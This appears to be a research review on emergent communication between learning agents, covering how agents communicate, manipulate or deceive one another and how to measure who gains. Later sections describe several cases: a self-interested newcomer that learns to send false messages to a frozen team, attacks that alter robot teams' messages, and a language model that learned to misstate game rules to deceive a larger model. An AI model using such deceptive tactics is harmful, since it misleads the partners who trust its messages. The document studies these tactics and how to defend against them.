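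The lowest total loss rose roughly in proportion to the bias. At moderate biases it stayed clearly below the loss of 180 degrees expected without communication, so agents with partly conflicting interests had learned to communicate. At a bias of 120 degrees, the agents transferred little information, and did so erratically. At a bias of 180 degrees, the messages carried no information after some instability early in training.

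These results come from the best settings out of 100, so they show what learning can achieve more than what it usually achieves. The total can also hide an unequal outcome. When the researchers replaced symbols with continuous messages, for example, the listener often gained while the speaker lost.

Communication failed at 120 degrees even though both agents could have gained from it. An answer halfway between the two targets would have left each with a loss of 60 degrees instead of 90. But once the listener can tell where its own target is, it does better to go there, which leaves the speaker with a loss of 120 degrees, so the speaker would have been better off sending noise.

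Noukhovitch and colleagues say that their results match Crawford and Sobel's theory. The trend does match, but the kind of equilibrium found in the budget problem cannot exist on the circle for any bias above zero. The same reasoning about boundaries applies, so each interval must differ in length from its neighbour by four times the bias, always in the same direction. Intervals on a line can keep growing until they reach the end, but on a circle they lead back to the first interval, which would have to be longer than itself.

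The agents must therefore have communicated at 30 and 60 degrees without a stable code of that kind. This fits the researchers' remark that their agents generally never converged to one policy, although the losses stayed low. Like the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, these experiments trained both sides together, so they provide little evidence about a listener that has stopped learning.

### The dispute over negotiation

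An earlier experiment had suggested that agents with their own goals could not learn to use cheap talk. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divided a random pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew how much it valued each kind of item but not how much the other did. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they did not agree within a randomly chosen limit of four to ten turns, both received nothing.

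Cao and colleagues tested agents with either, both or neither of two communication channels. The proposal channel showed each agent the other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. The other channel carried cheap talk, a string of symbols with no fixed meaning. Without the proposal channel, accepted proposals were still binding but stayed hidden, so an agent could accept a division it had never seen.

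Self-interested agents that saw each other's proposals learned to divide the items fairly, and each obtained more than half of the value available to it. When they could exchange only symbols, one agent took everything, and which one did so varied at random. Their messages were mostly one repeated symbol. Together they earned 75% of the highest possible joint reward, compared with 77% when they had no channel. When each agent was instead rewarded for the pair's total, they earned 99% with the symbols and 95% without a channel.

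Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They cited Crawford and Sobel for the view that we should expect no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That claim is stronger than the theory supports, since a bias of 0.05 in the budget problem still allows three distinct messages. They also suggested that the agents failed partly because they played each game with no memory of earlier ones. In a repeated game, an agent could punish a partner whose words and proposals did not match.

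Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment and reached a different explanation. The original code was not public, so they worked with the original researchers. They largely reproduced the results for visible proposals. Like Cao and colleagues, they also found that one agent takes nearly everything when there is no channel, although in their runs it was the first mover and in the original it was the second. After several weeks, they still could not reproduce the cheap-talk result. In the original runs, the two agents' shares fluctuated but were about equal on average. In the new runs, the first mover took nearly everything, just as it did without a channel.

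One possible reason was that inventing a code was too hard for the agents. To test this, the researchers replaced the strings of symbols with a mask. For each kind of item, an agent chose whether to reveal or hide that part of its proposal. An agent could communicate its full proposal by leaving all three parts visible, without learning a code.

The rewards did not change. The second agent often revealed its proposals, while the first mover learned to hide all of its own. This was the right policy for the first mover, which took nearly all the items when proposals were hidden but only slightly more than half of the available value when both agents could see them. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that the first mover had learned not to communicate.

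The masking test is good evidence about the team's own runs, because the agents stayed silent even after it removed the difficulty of learning a code. It is weaker evidence about the original runs, where neither agent had a lasting advantage to protect when using cheap talk. Both teams agree that the symbols did not benefit the agents.

If the first mover stayed silent because silence earned it a higher reward, then removing that advantage should make it communicate. Noukhovitch and colleagues removed the separate signal for accepting a proposal, so the game ended only when an agent proposed the same division its partner had just proposed. Without a communication channel, both agents did badly because neither could see the proposal it had to match. With cheap talk, both earned more, although their rewards fluctuated and the total remained low.

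The agents still played each game only once, so they did not need repetition to learn to communicate. The new rule removed the first mover's advantage, but it also made the game more cooperative than the original, because neither agent could earn anything unless both named the same division. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that self-interested agents can learn to use cheap talk when each would do badly without communicating.

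### When only the speaker knows the stakes

In the negotiation game, the first mover had learned from experience that openness would put it at a disadvantage. In other cases, a listener may lack information about whether its interests match the speaker's in the current round. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, using agents that had to decide whether to invest in a common fund.

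In the two-player version, each agent has four coins and either invests them all or keeps them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor and divides the result equally between the two agents, whether or not they invested. The factor changes from round to round and can be 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. At 2.5 and 3.5, each agent earns more by investing, whatever the other does. At 0.5, investing reduces the total number of coins. At 1.5, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Each ends up with six coins if both invest and four if neither does, but an agent that keeps its coins while the other invests ends up with seven and leaves the other with three.

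One agent saw the true factor, while the other saw it with so much random error that it often could not tell the games apart. Orzan and colleagues compared pairs that could not communicate with pairs in which the informed agent could send a message before both chose. The earnings in the table are calculated from the investment rates they report.

| Factor | Listener invests: no channel / channel | Speaker invests: no channel / channel | Listener's coins: no channel / channel | Speaker's coins: no channel / channel |
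|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% / 95% | 0% / 9% | 3.5 / 1.2 | 4.2 / 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 36% / 96% | 1% / 17% | 3.7 / 3.6 | 5.1 / 6.7 |
| 2.5 | 61% / 97% | 100% / 89% | 9.6 / 9.4 | 8.1 / 9.7 |
| 3.5 | 80% / 97% | 100% / 90% | 13.4 / 13.2 | 12.6 / 13.5 |

With the channel, the listener invested almost every time in all four games, including the one where investing destroys value. Without it, the listener had used its own noisy reading of the factor to invest more often when the factor was high. Adding the channel lowered the listener's average earnings across the four games from about 7.5 coins to 6.9, while the speaker's rose from 7.5 to 8.7. The listener earned slightly less even in the two games where both agents should invest, because the speaker invested less often.

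A listener that ignored these messages and relied on its own reading would have avoided the large loss at a factor of 0.5. But the listener was not free to learn this, because Orzan and colleagues trained the agents with the signalling and listening training losses from Eccles and colleagues, which push the listener to respond to messages. They did not also test the same pairs with a channel but without those training losses, so we cannot tell from their results how much was due to the speaker's skill at deception and how much to the pressure on the listener to respond.

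The same training worked better when both agents were equally uncertain and both could send messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average rate of investment rose from 20% without a channel to 54% with one. Each agent's messages also matched its own actions, unlike the informed speaker's. Neither agent knew enough to exploit the other reliably, and each gained when both invested. At a factor of 0.5, however, the channel left the agents slightly worse off, because they invested 10% of the time with it and never without it.

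Orzan and colleagues also gave some listeners a statistical model that used the factors they had observed to estimate how likely each of the four games was. When only the speaker knew the true factor, a listener with this model invested 47% of the time with messages and 36% without them when the factor was 0.5. The channel cost this listener an average of about 0.1 coins a round, compared with 0.7 for the listener without the model.

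## How can communication be told from manipulation?

In the public-goods experiment by Orzan and colleagues, adding a communication channel raised the two agents' combined earnings from about 15 coins a round to 15.5, but the listener earned less than it had without one. A researcher who looked only at the total would have judged the channel a success. A higher total guarantees that both agents have gained only when they share one reward. Other common measures of communication have the same weakness.

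### Information without benefit

Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures that deep-learning researchers were using and found that most were based only on the speaker's behavior. One example is speaker consistency, which is how well an agent's messages predict its own next action. It stayed the same in their scrambling experiment, and it remained high (0.171, compared with 0.202 normally) even when they did not train the part of the network that produces messages.

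They also tested the listeners directly, using the causal influence of communication (CIC). In 89% of the games with two actions per agent, CIC was within 2% of its value when messages have no effect. With eight actions, the share was 99.9%. The messages did not improve rewards either. In the two-action games, agents earned an average of 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

The agents had little reason to listen, because each could see both agents' payoffs. Lowe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an agent's next action, and the network did about as well without the agent's message as with it. The messages were informative, but they repeated what the listener could already work out.

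CIC avoids this problem because it measures the listener's response, but it doesn't distinguish a hostile speaker from a helpful one. If a hostile speaker swaps the cards in the door game, the cards still carry one bit of information about the prize, and a listener that keeps following them still has a CIC of one bit. Both figures would be the same for a speaker who wanted the listener to win, and only the listener's payoff would differ.

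*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* similarly points out that any measure based on how signals change the probabilities of states gives the same result whether the receiver responds with the best action in every state or the worst. Informative signals also don't show that the two sides want the same thing. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) searched a large space of signalling games and found rare cases in which informative signals persist at equilibrium even though the players have no common interest by either of two measures.

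### Who gains from a signal

Biologists faced this problem earlier, because many animal signals pass between rivals, or between predators and prey. *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* (Noble, 1999) summarises an influential 1984 account by John Krebs and Richard Dawkins, which describes signalling as a contest between mind-reading and manipulation. A dog that flees when an opponent bares its teeth is mind-reading, since it uses the bared teeth to predict an attack. If the opponent is not willing or able to fight, it is manipulating the mind-reader. Krebs and Dawkins also recognised cooperative signals, such as those bees use to direct their hive-mates to nectar.

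Noble sorts signals by whether the sender and receiver each gain or lose from them. If only one gains, their interests conflict. If both lose, there is no conflict, because neither has a reason to continue. In Noble's models, signalling evolved only when both gained. Those models assume that receivers can stop responding to signals whenever that suits them better. A receiver with a frozen policy cannot do this, and one trained with a listening loss is penalised for doing so.

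Noukhovitch and colleagues brought the distinction into research on learning agents. They count information transfer as communication only if both agents benefit, and as manipulation if one dominates the other. Either the sender or the receiver can be the manipulator.

*Self-Assembling Games* (Barrett and Skyrms, 2015) shows how either side can come to exploit the other. It starts from Lewis's signalling game, in which both players adapt, and fixes one player's behaviour. In a cue-reading game, the sender's behaviour is fixed and the receiver learns to take advantage of it. In a sensory-manipulation game, the receiver's responses are fixed and the sender learns which signals trigger them. The paper's example of sensory manipulation is a group of frog species whose females share a preference for certain sounds, such as low-frequency "chucks". The males of different species appear to have evolved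 calls that exploit different parts of this preference.

A fixed policy becomes a weakness when the player that adapts to it has a different goal. If the two players have the same goal, the one that adapts learns the other's code, and both do well.

### When the listener reads too much

The circle game provides the clearest case of a listener exploiting a speaker. The two agents' targets are a fixed angle apart, and only the speaker sees its target. Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the symbols with a continuous message. The speaker's network set the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the listener received a number drawn from that curve.

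The two agents' total loss was lower with this channel than with the one that used symbols, but only the listener benefited. In the best runs at biases of 120 and 150 degrees, the listener found its own target almost exactly, while the speaker's loss was usually close to the full bias. Without communication, the speaker's loss would have been only 90 degrees. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that the listener was extracting the target from the messages "despite the sender's best efforts".

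The arithmetic at a bias of 120 degrees shows why the total missed this.

| Outcome | Listener's loss | Speaker's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 |
| Listener decodes its target perfectly | 0 | 120 | 120 | 14,400 |
| Answer halfway between the targets | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |

Any answer on the shorter arc between the targets gives a sum of 120. If the answer lies d degrees from the speaker's target, the losses are d and 120 − d, and d cancels when we add them. The sum of squares depends on where the answer falls:

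d² + (120 − d)² = 2(d − 60)² + 7,200.

The sum of squares is smallest when d is 60, so it favours an even split. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore propose using it to choose between training settings. Each agent still trains on its own loss.

They call the measure a heuristic and warn that the run it selects may still be manipulative. In the table, perfect decoding scores 14,400, better than the 16,200 for no information, although the speaker would have preferred no information. Perfect decoding leaves the speaker worse off than no information at any bias above 90 degrees, but the sum of squares ranks it as worse only above about 127 degrees. The measure is useful for comparing informative outcomes with each other, but it cannot replace a check on each agent's loss.

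The same pattern appeared when the researchers plotted the results for all 100 combinations of training settings. With continuous messages, the speaker's loss tended to exceed the listener's by the full bias. At 120 and 150 degrees, very few of these combinations left the speaker better off than it would have been without communication. With symbols, the losses were usually closer together, though some of those runs also showed manipulation.

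The speaker could have protected itself by sending pure noise, but it apparently did not learn to. In another experiment, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the speaker's network output the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself. This small change made manipulation much rarer and divided the losses more evenly. They suggest that the original speakers did badly partly because they were hard to optimise. The experiment therefore shows that a poorly trained speaker can reveal information it would do better to hide, but not that continuous channels generally favour listeners.

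### Comparing each agent with its own baseline

The practical test is to compare each agent's average reward with what it would earn without the channel. If both earn more, they are communicating. If one gains and the other loses, the first is manipulating the second. By this test, the informed speaker in the public-goods game manipulated the listener, while the listener in the circle game manipulated the speaker when biases were large. If both earn less, communication has failed, as when a listener that shares the speaker's goal trusts a code that is less reliable than its own best guess.

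The result of comparing agents with and without a channel depends on how the channel is removed. Lowe and colleagues recommend training the agents from scratch under both conditions. They advise against the simplest method, switching the channel off after training, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. An agent may fail when the messages it receives suddenly become zeros, even if those messages never contained anything useful.

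*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* defines the baseline theoretically, as each agent's average payoff when the listener uses the best strategy that ignores all signals. In the door game, the listener's baseline is its average payoff from always opening the likelier door. If agents trained without a channel fail to find that strategy, the baseline measured from them is too low for the listener, and a harmful channel can look harmless.

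A baseline can also be unfair. In the negotiation game, one agent took nearly everything when proposals were hidden, so the test, applied strictly, would count the fairer division reached with visible proposals as manipulation by the other agent. The supposedly manipulated agent would also differ between the runs by Cao and colleagues and those by Noukhovitch and colleagues, because a different mover had the advantage in each.

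Some outcomes pass the test even though they entirely favor one agent. At a bias of 60 degrees, a listener that decodes its target perfectly has a loss of 0 and the speaker has a loss of 60, both below 90. To identify such cases, Noukhovitch and colleagues also compare each agent's loss with the bias, which is an agent's loss when the answer lands exactly on the other's target.

Averages can also hide regular deception. In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) simulated a sender and a receiver that first learn an honest alarm code over a million rounds in which both benefit from it. The sender then becomes able to raise a false alarm when it has a chance to steal food. Capuchin monkeys similarly give false alarm calls that drive dominant monkeys away from bananas. In the simulation, a predator is present in half the rounds and a safe chance to steal arises in a quarter.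 The sender typically learns to lie in that quarter, and the code remains in use.

If the sender takes every such chance, one alarm in three is false. A receiver that flees at every alarm still acts correctly in 75% of rounds, compared with 50% if it ignored the signals. The sender also gains, so the pair passes the test. But this result depends on how common predators are. If a predator appeared in only one round in ten, and the sender could steal in half of the others, the same receiver would act correctly in 55% of rounds, compared with 90% if it never fled. A channel that benefits a receiver under test conditions can therefore harm it in other conditions, even if neither agent changes its policy.

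One approach is to compare the sender's and receiver's payoffs separately for each situation in which the sender signals. Skyrms and Barrett do this for *Photuris* fireflies, whose females imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach. The sender gains from the flash whether she is a *Photinus* ready to mate or a hungry *Photuris*, but the male gains only in the first case.

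Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that judging signals one at a time can be misleading. On this view, the sender and receiver jointly manage a channel of limited capacity, and each tries to keep its own errors low. A signal may look exploitative even though it belongs to a code that serves both equally well. Looking at signals individually can show where an agent loses, but only the overall average shows whether it loses more than it gains.

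The timing of the comparison matters too. Noble describes reciprocal altruism, in which one animal gives something up to help another and later receives a larger benefit in return. If the comparison stops before the favour is returned, the first animal appears to be exploited. Stopping too early can also make exploitation look like cooperation, which is the more dangerous mistake for an agent that relies on a channel. In the simulation by Skyrms and Barrett, comparing payoffs during the first million rounds would show that both sides gained, because the sender could not yet lie.

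## What happens when a self-interested agent joins a team that trusts its channel?

In Skyrms and Barrett's simulation, the sender began to lie only after the alarm code had long benefited both sides. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tested a similar change in teams of neural networks. They trained each team to cooperate over a shared channel, froze its policies, and replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward. In all three tasks, the new agent learned to send messages that raised its own return and lowered the team's.

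### A team that shares what it sees

The agents move around a grid and see only the area near them. Each agent's network compresses what it sees into a vector, which is its message. A graph neural network passes these vectors to every agent within a set distance and relays them over several hops. Each agent receives weighted sums of the incoming vectors, not separate messages, so it cannot easily tell which sender contributed what. A final network then chooses the agent's action.

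As in DIAL and CommNet, gradients flow back through the channel during training. The cooperative agents all use copies of one network. Each earns its own reward, but training maximises the sum of these rewards, so the game is in effect fully cooperative. Blumenkamp and Prorok added no reward for signalling or listening.

In the coverage task, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid with randomly placed obstacles. An agent earns 1 whenever it enters a cell that no agent has visited. In split coverage, a wall with a single gap divides the grid. The agents start on the left and earn rewards only for cells on the right. In path planning, 16 agents must each reach their own goal on a 12-by-12 grid laid out like a warehouse. Two agents cannot occupy the same cell, and an agent earns 1 for each of the 50 steps that it spends at its goal.

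### One member with a different goal

The table gives the average return per agent, with the standard deviation over 100 test rounds. A silent newcomer is one that could not send messages to the others.

| Task | Agents | All cooperative, no channel | All cooperative, with channel | Silent newcomer | Newcomer sends messages | After the team resumes training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 63.2 ± 5.9 | 67.1 ± 2.8 | 58.6 ± 2.3 | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 60.8 ± 2.7 |
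| Coverage | Newcomer | – | – | 45.5 ± 10.0 | 103.7 ± 21.1 | 32.9 ± 13.3 |
| Split coverage | Team | 38.9 ± 11.0 | 52.9 ± 0.5 | 47.5 ± 1.9 | 34.8 ± 3.0 | 50.8 ± 1.4 |
| Split coverage | Newcomer | – | – | 27.6 ± 9.4 | 90.9 ± 15.0 | 10.4 ± 6.8 |
| Path planning | Team | 22.4 ± 6.6 | 29.1 ± 6.0 | 28.0 ± 6.6 | 8.9 ± 4.3 | 27.1 ± 5.0 |
| Path planning | Newcomer | – | – | 17.8 ± 19.8 | 37.7 ± 10.1 | 5.6 ± 13.8 |

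When the self-interested agent could not send messages, it earned less than its team-mates in every task, so ignoring their rewards was not enough to give it an advantage. Being able to send messages raised its return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning, and it then earned more than they did.

In the two coverage tasks, the newcomer's messages mostly transferred reward to it from the five team members. The total return of all the agents barely changed in coverage, from about 339 with a silent newcomer to 332 with one that sent messages, and it stayed at 265 in split coverage. In path planning, the total fell from about 438 to 171. The newcomer spent 20 more steps at its goal, while each of the 15 others spent 19 fewer at theirs. The newcomer's training did nothing to discourage this, because only its own reward counted.

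The losses were also large compared with the gains from having a channel. In the all-cooperative teams, a channel raised each agent's return by 3.9 in coverage, 14.0 in split coverage and 6.7 in path planning. The newcomer's messages lowered each team member's return by 13.0, 12.7 and 19.1 respectively. In coverage and path planning, the loss was about three times the gain. This comparison is rough, because the teams trained without a channel contained no self-interested member.

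The path-planning figures need some caution. The 112% gain is measured against the silent newcomer's average return, which varied so much between rounds that the standard deviation exceeded the average. Over 100 rounds, a difference of 20 steps is still too large to be chance. But the standard deviations measure variation between test rounds, so they don't show much about how the result would change if someone repeated the training.

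### Were the messages false?

To find out what the newcomer was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network, an interpreter, to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. They trained it on 50,000 pairs of observations and messages from the cooperative agents. When they applied it to new messages, the reconstructions matched what the cooperative agents had seen, but the newcomer's messages gave a false picture of the cells it had visited in the coverage tasks and a false goal in path planning.

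This interpreter can decode only the team's code, so a newcomer using a different code would also appear to be sending falsehoods, whatever effect its messages had. Blumenkamp and Prorok therefore trained a second interpreter on the combined signal inside each listener, to reconstruct that listener's estimate of what the whole team had covered. When the newcomer could send messages, the estimates became wrong. This is better evidence of deception because it shows how the messages affected the listeners.

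A later experiment separated the effect of false messages from the effect of having a competitor on the grid. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, Piazza and Behzadan (2023) used Blumenkamp and Prorok's code to rerun the coverage task on a smaller scale, with one newcomer and three cooperative agents. When they made the newcomer send correct messages, the team did about as well as when the newcomer sent none. They concluded that the false messages caused most of the damage. They also found that the newcomer's gains were direct losses for the team, as the totals from the original coverage tasks suggest.

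### Contested resources and frozen listeners

The newcomer did not aim to harm the team. Blumenkamp and Prorok confirmed this with a version of split coverage with no gap in the wall. They put the newcomer in the left half and the team in the right half, and rewarded the newcomer for covering its own side. Messages could still cross the wall. The newcomer learned to cover its half, the team's return stayed level, and switching the newcomer's messages on or off made no difference to either. When they put the newcomer in the same half as the team, it manipulated the team again.

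A self-interested agent learned to mislead its partners only when they competed for something. The original tasks all involved such competition. Only the first agent to enter an unvisited cell earned a reward, and in path planning the agents had separate goals but competed for room to move.

The newcomer also had unusual help in learning what to send. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make its own successful actions more likely. Blumenkamp and Prorok's training rule extends this to the actions of the whole team:

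update = average of Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) × A.

The sum runs over all the agents, and πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability of the action agent j took, given everything the agents have observed. A is the newcomer's advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the newcomer's weights only.

Suppose a team-mate turns left and leaves a corridor of unvisited cells to the newcomer. The newcomer does better than expected, so A is positive. The update then changes the newcomer's message to make the team-mate more likely to turn left in that situation. To calculate this change, the algorithm has to trace the message's effect through the team-mate's network, which requires access to that network's weights. Noukhovitch and colleagues ruled out this kind of access as an unfair advantage between competitors. During training, the newcomer also benefited from a central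 estimate of its expected return, based on the full state of the grid.

The team could not respond because its policies stayed fixed while the newcomer trained. The newcomer trained for at least twice as many steps as the team had, and for more than seven times as many in split coverage. This is a large-scale case of what Barrett and Skyrms call sensory manipulation.

When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the team resume training, the newcomer's advantage disappeared. In the coverage task, the team's return recovered to 60.8, while the newcomer's fell to 32.9, well below the 45.5 it had earned without communicating. The other tasks showed the same pattern.

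An agent that receives only sums of messages cannot ignore one sender, so the team must have recovered in some other way. The honest members may have changed how they encoded their messages. Piazza and Behzadan's rerun gives some support for this. A filter they had fitted to the team's original messages stopped working after the team resumed training, probably because the new messages no longer resembled the old ones.

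In that rerun, the newcomer's policy was frozen while the team adapted. Blumenkamp and Prorok left it to future work to test what happens when both sides keep learning. Their result therefore shows that a team can learn to withstand one fixed deceiver, much as a listener in the door game can learn that the cards have been swapped. A team whose own policies were permanently frozen would not recover even from that deceiver, and a newcomer that kept learning might find another way to mislead a team that had adapted.

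### Manipulating a team without inside access

A real competitor would rarely have its partners' weights. *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) studies an outsider that has recordings of what the robots observed, sent and did, but no access to their networks or rewards. The outsider also cannot practise on the team. Instead, it uses the recordings to build models that imitate the robots, and learns from these models how to alter messages so that the robots depart from their usual behaviour.

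Wu and colleagues compared these alterations with random ones that changed the same number of bits. The learned alterations reduced the team's reward more in three simulated tasks. In one task, which resembles the door game, a speaker knows which of three coloured places is the right one, and a listener has to go there. The learned alterations could send the listener to the wrong place, but the random ones did not. With physical robots, the learned alterations kept the listener about twice as far from its target on average as the random ones did (0.43 against 0.21), although this test covered only three rounds.

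In another task, robots chased a target that each could see only at close range. Random changes to their messages had almost no effect, because the robots could also use what they saw. The learned alterations, which were chosen to mislead the robots, still made them miss the target, sometimes when it was in view.

This outsider differs from Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer in two ways. It could change other robots' messages, while a dishonest member controls only its own. It was also trained to disrupt the team, not to earn something for itself. Wu and colleagues thus show that an attacker can mislead a listener without ever seeing the listener's weights, but not that an agent pursuing its own reward would discover how to do so.

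Inside access is not always enough for an attack to succeed, either. In a larger test, Standen, Kim and Szabo (*Finding the Weakest Link*, 2026) attacked teams of up to 20 agents in five environments, with full knowledge of the agents' networks. At each step they chose to attack, they altered some of the messages one agent received. Some teams shared their raw observations, and others used RIAL to learn a code with only four symbols.

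The teams that shared observations were much easier to disrupt. In the largest environment, a road network with four junctions, they averaged 0.14 collisions per round without interference and as many as 22 with it. The RIAL teams went from 0.16 to at most 0.67. In the two tasks where agents hunt prey, the alterations reduced the catch of teams that shared observations but had no significant effect on the RIAL teams' catch.

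A small vocabulary may limit what an attacker can do, but a team that had never learned to use its messages would look just as robust. In the navigation task, the undisturbed RIAL team earned less than half as much as the team that shared observations (0.68 against 1.56), so its messages may have been of little use there. But in the road network with four junctions, the undisturbed RIAL team did slightly better than the team that shared observations, so poor communication is a less likely explanation for its robustness.

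In navigation, several of the mildest attacks even raised the observation-sharing team's reward, from 1.56 to about 2. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had not learned the best behaviour.

### A channel with nothing useful in it

All these teams had a reason to trust their messages, because their members had trained on a common goal. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, found that even training against an opponent does not reliably teach an agent to ignore what that opponent sends.

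Czempin and Gleave used a zero-sum game called Simple Push, in which two agents move on a plane with two landmarks. One landmark is the target, and only the defender knows which. The aggressor gains by being close to the target and keeping the defender away. Czempin and Gleave first trained the two sides against each other, then froze one side and trained a new adversary against it. The adversary could play against its victim as often as its training allowed, but could not inspect the victim's weights.

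In the original game, the adversaries failed to do better than the opponents their victims had trained with. Czempin and Gleave then added a cheap-talk channel that let each agent send the other a token from a fixed set at every step. With 50 tokens, a new adversary playing the defender earned almost twice as much as the original defender, while an adversary playing the aggressor gained only slightly. The researchers suggest this is because only the defender knows which landmark is the target, so the aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender.

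The size of the channel mattered too. In a small test with 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens, adversaries succeeded at 50 or more and failed below 25. Czempin and Gleave's explanation is that each extra token adds to the inputs the victim's network has to handle, which gives an adversary another way to put it in a situation it handles badly. Training had not taught these victims to ignore the tokens, as an optimal player would.

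Testing only four sizes cannot locate a threshold or show that other games have one. The test also does not establish how the tokens affected the victim. They may have misled an aggressor that had learned to interpret the defender's messages, or they may have been meaningless to it and disrupted its behaviour only because they were unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues had warned of the second problem when they advised against switching off a channel after training.

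Czempin and Gleave expect agents trained in zero-sum games to be harder to exploit than agents that have learned to cooperate, because zero-sum training gives them practice against a hostile opponent. If so, a cooperative team like Blumenkamp and Prorok's should be more vulnerable than Czempin and Gleave's victims to an adversary that learns by trial and error. Neither experiment tested this. Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer trained through its partners' networks, and Czempin and Gleave's adversaries, which had no such access, faced victims trained in competition.

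### Language models in the newcomer's place

More recent experiments with language models come closer to this combination, although the agents use ordinary language instead of an invented code. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message each, then simultaneously claim coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. The pair earns most if both reveal their hands truthfully and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins.

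Piche and colleagues trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model to maximise its own reward against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The small model learned only from the conversations and their outcomes. After about 50 training steps, it began to gain at the larger model's expense, and the gap kept growing. One tactic was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, although it could have rejected them using general knowledge.

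The result held on average over three training runs, and a single run against another OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, had a similar result. Both frozen models were set to low reasoning effort. In one recorded exchange, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about arithmetic but not about whether its partner might be lying, so a model that reasoned for longer might have noticed. Still, the experiment shows that a learner can find a deception that works on a fixed listener without access to the listener's weights.

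In the same paper, Piche and colleagues trained two copies of a model as a team, rewarding them for their combined earnings, and each earned 49.9 a round, almost the maximum. When these cooperators were paired with agents trained only for their own reward, they earned 17.5 and their partners earned 50.6. Two self-interested agents playing each other earned 27.5 each, so a cooperator with a selfish partner would have done better by being selfish too.

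Most of this loss can be explained by the cooperator giving way to a partner that never does, even if neither lies. Suppose both players report their hands truthfully, the cooperator claims all ten coins when it wins and none when it loses, and its partner always claims ten. The cooperator then gets five coins worth 10 each in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 25. Greedy claims alone would thus account for about three quarters of the drop from 49.9 to 17.5. When the self-interested agents played each other, they usually told the truth about their hands and then claimed everything.

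A similar problem affects a result by Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*. They trained copies of one language model on invented documents that described the users of AI chatbots as either mostly helpful or mostly exploitative. They then placed one copy in each group with four reference agents that shared a limited resource. All 15 groups with a copy trained on the exploitative descriptions exhausted the resource before the twelve-month simulation ended, while 14 of 15 groups with a copy trained on the helpful ones sustained it. Every agent trained on the exploitative descriptions privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. But an agent can exhaust a shared resource simply by taking too much, so we can't tell how much these agents' messages contributed to the collapse.

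Piche and colleagues also trained agents to cooperate with partners that cooperated and to withdraw cooperation from those that did not. They then froze these agents and paired them with new learners trained to maximize only their own reward. Over eight training runs, the learners failed to gain an advantage over the frozen agents and learned to cooperate with them.

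## Why might rewarding agents for using a channel make them easier to manipulate?

Blumenkamp and Prorok gave their agents no reward for signalling or listening, yet a self-interested newcomer learned to mislead them. The task alone can therefore teach agents to trust a channel. Adding a shaping reward for using the channel may make agents even easier to manipulate, because they receive it whether or not using the channel otherwise benefits them.

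Eccles and colleagues raise this concern about their own method. Their two losses draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which the listener assumes that the speaker is being cooperative. In their conclusion, they warn that when interests diverge, both positive signalling and positive listening can harm an agent by making it easier to exploit. They add that the losses mainly serve to get the channel into use, so the problem may be smaller than it looks. The published sentence has the opposite meaning ("this may be as large a problem as it initially seems"), but it begins with "However", so the word "not" was almost certainly left out. They did not test the warning or the qualification.

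### A listener in a coin game

A simple game, invented for this report, makes the concern precise. A speaker secretly picks heads or tails with equal probability and sends one of two messages, "heads" or "tails". The listener then names a side, earning 1 if it matches the speaker's pick and losing 1 if it doesn't. An aligned speaker receives the same payoff as the listener, while an opponent receives the opposite.

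Suppose the listener names the side in the message with probability ½ + d. If d is 0, it ignores the messages, and if d is ½, it always follows them. An aligned speaker tells the truth, so the listener's average payoff is

(½ + d) − (½ − d) = 2d.

An opponent names the wrong side every time, and the listener's average payoff is −2d.

The listening loss scores the listener by the L1 distance between its behaviour with and without messages. Both messages are equally frequent, so without them the listener would name each side half the time. The distance is

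|(½ + d) − ½| + |(½ − d) − ½| = 2d.

The score thus equals both the listener's gain from an aligned speaker and its loss to an opponent, so training that raises the score increases both.

Now suppose that a share q of the listener's partners are aligned, the rest are opponents, and the listener cannot tell them apart. Its average payoff is 2d(2q − 1), so listening pays only if more than half of its partners are aligned. The stakes may also differ. If a round with an aligned partner is worth G and a round with an opponent puts L at risk, listening pays when

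q > L / (G + L).

For example, if opponents exploit the listener when three times as much is at stake, the listener breaks even only if at least three quarters of its partners are aligned.

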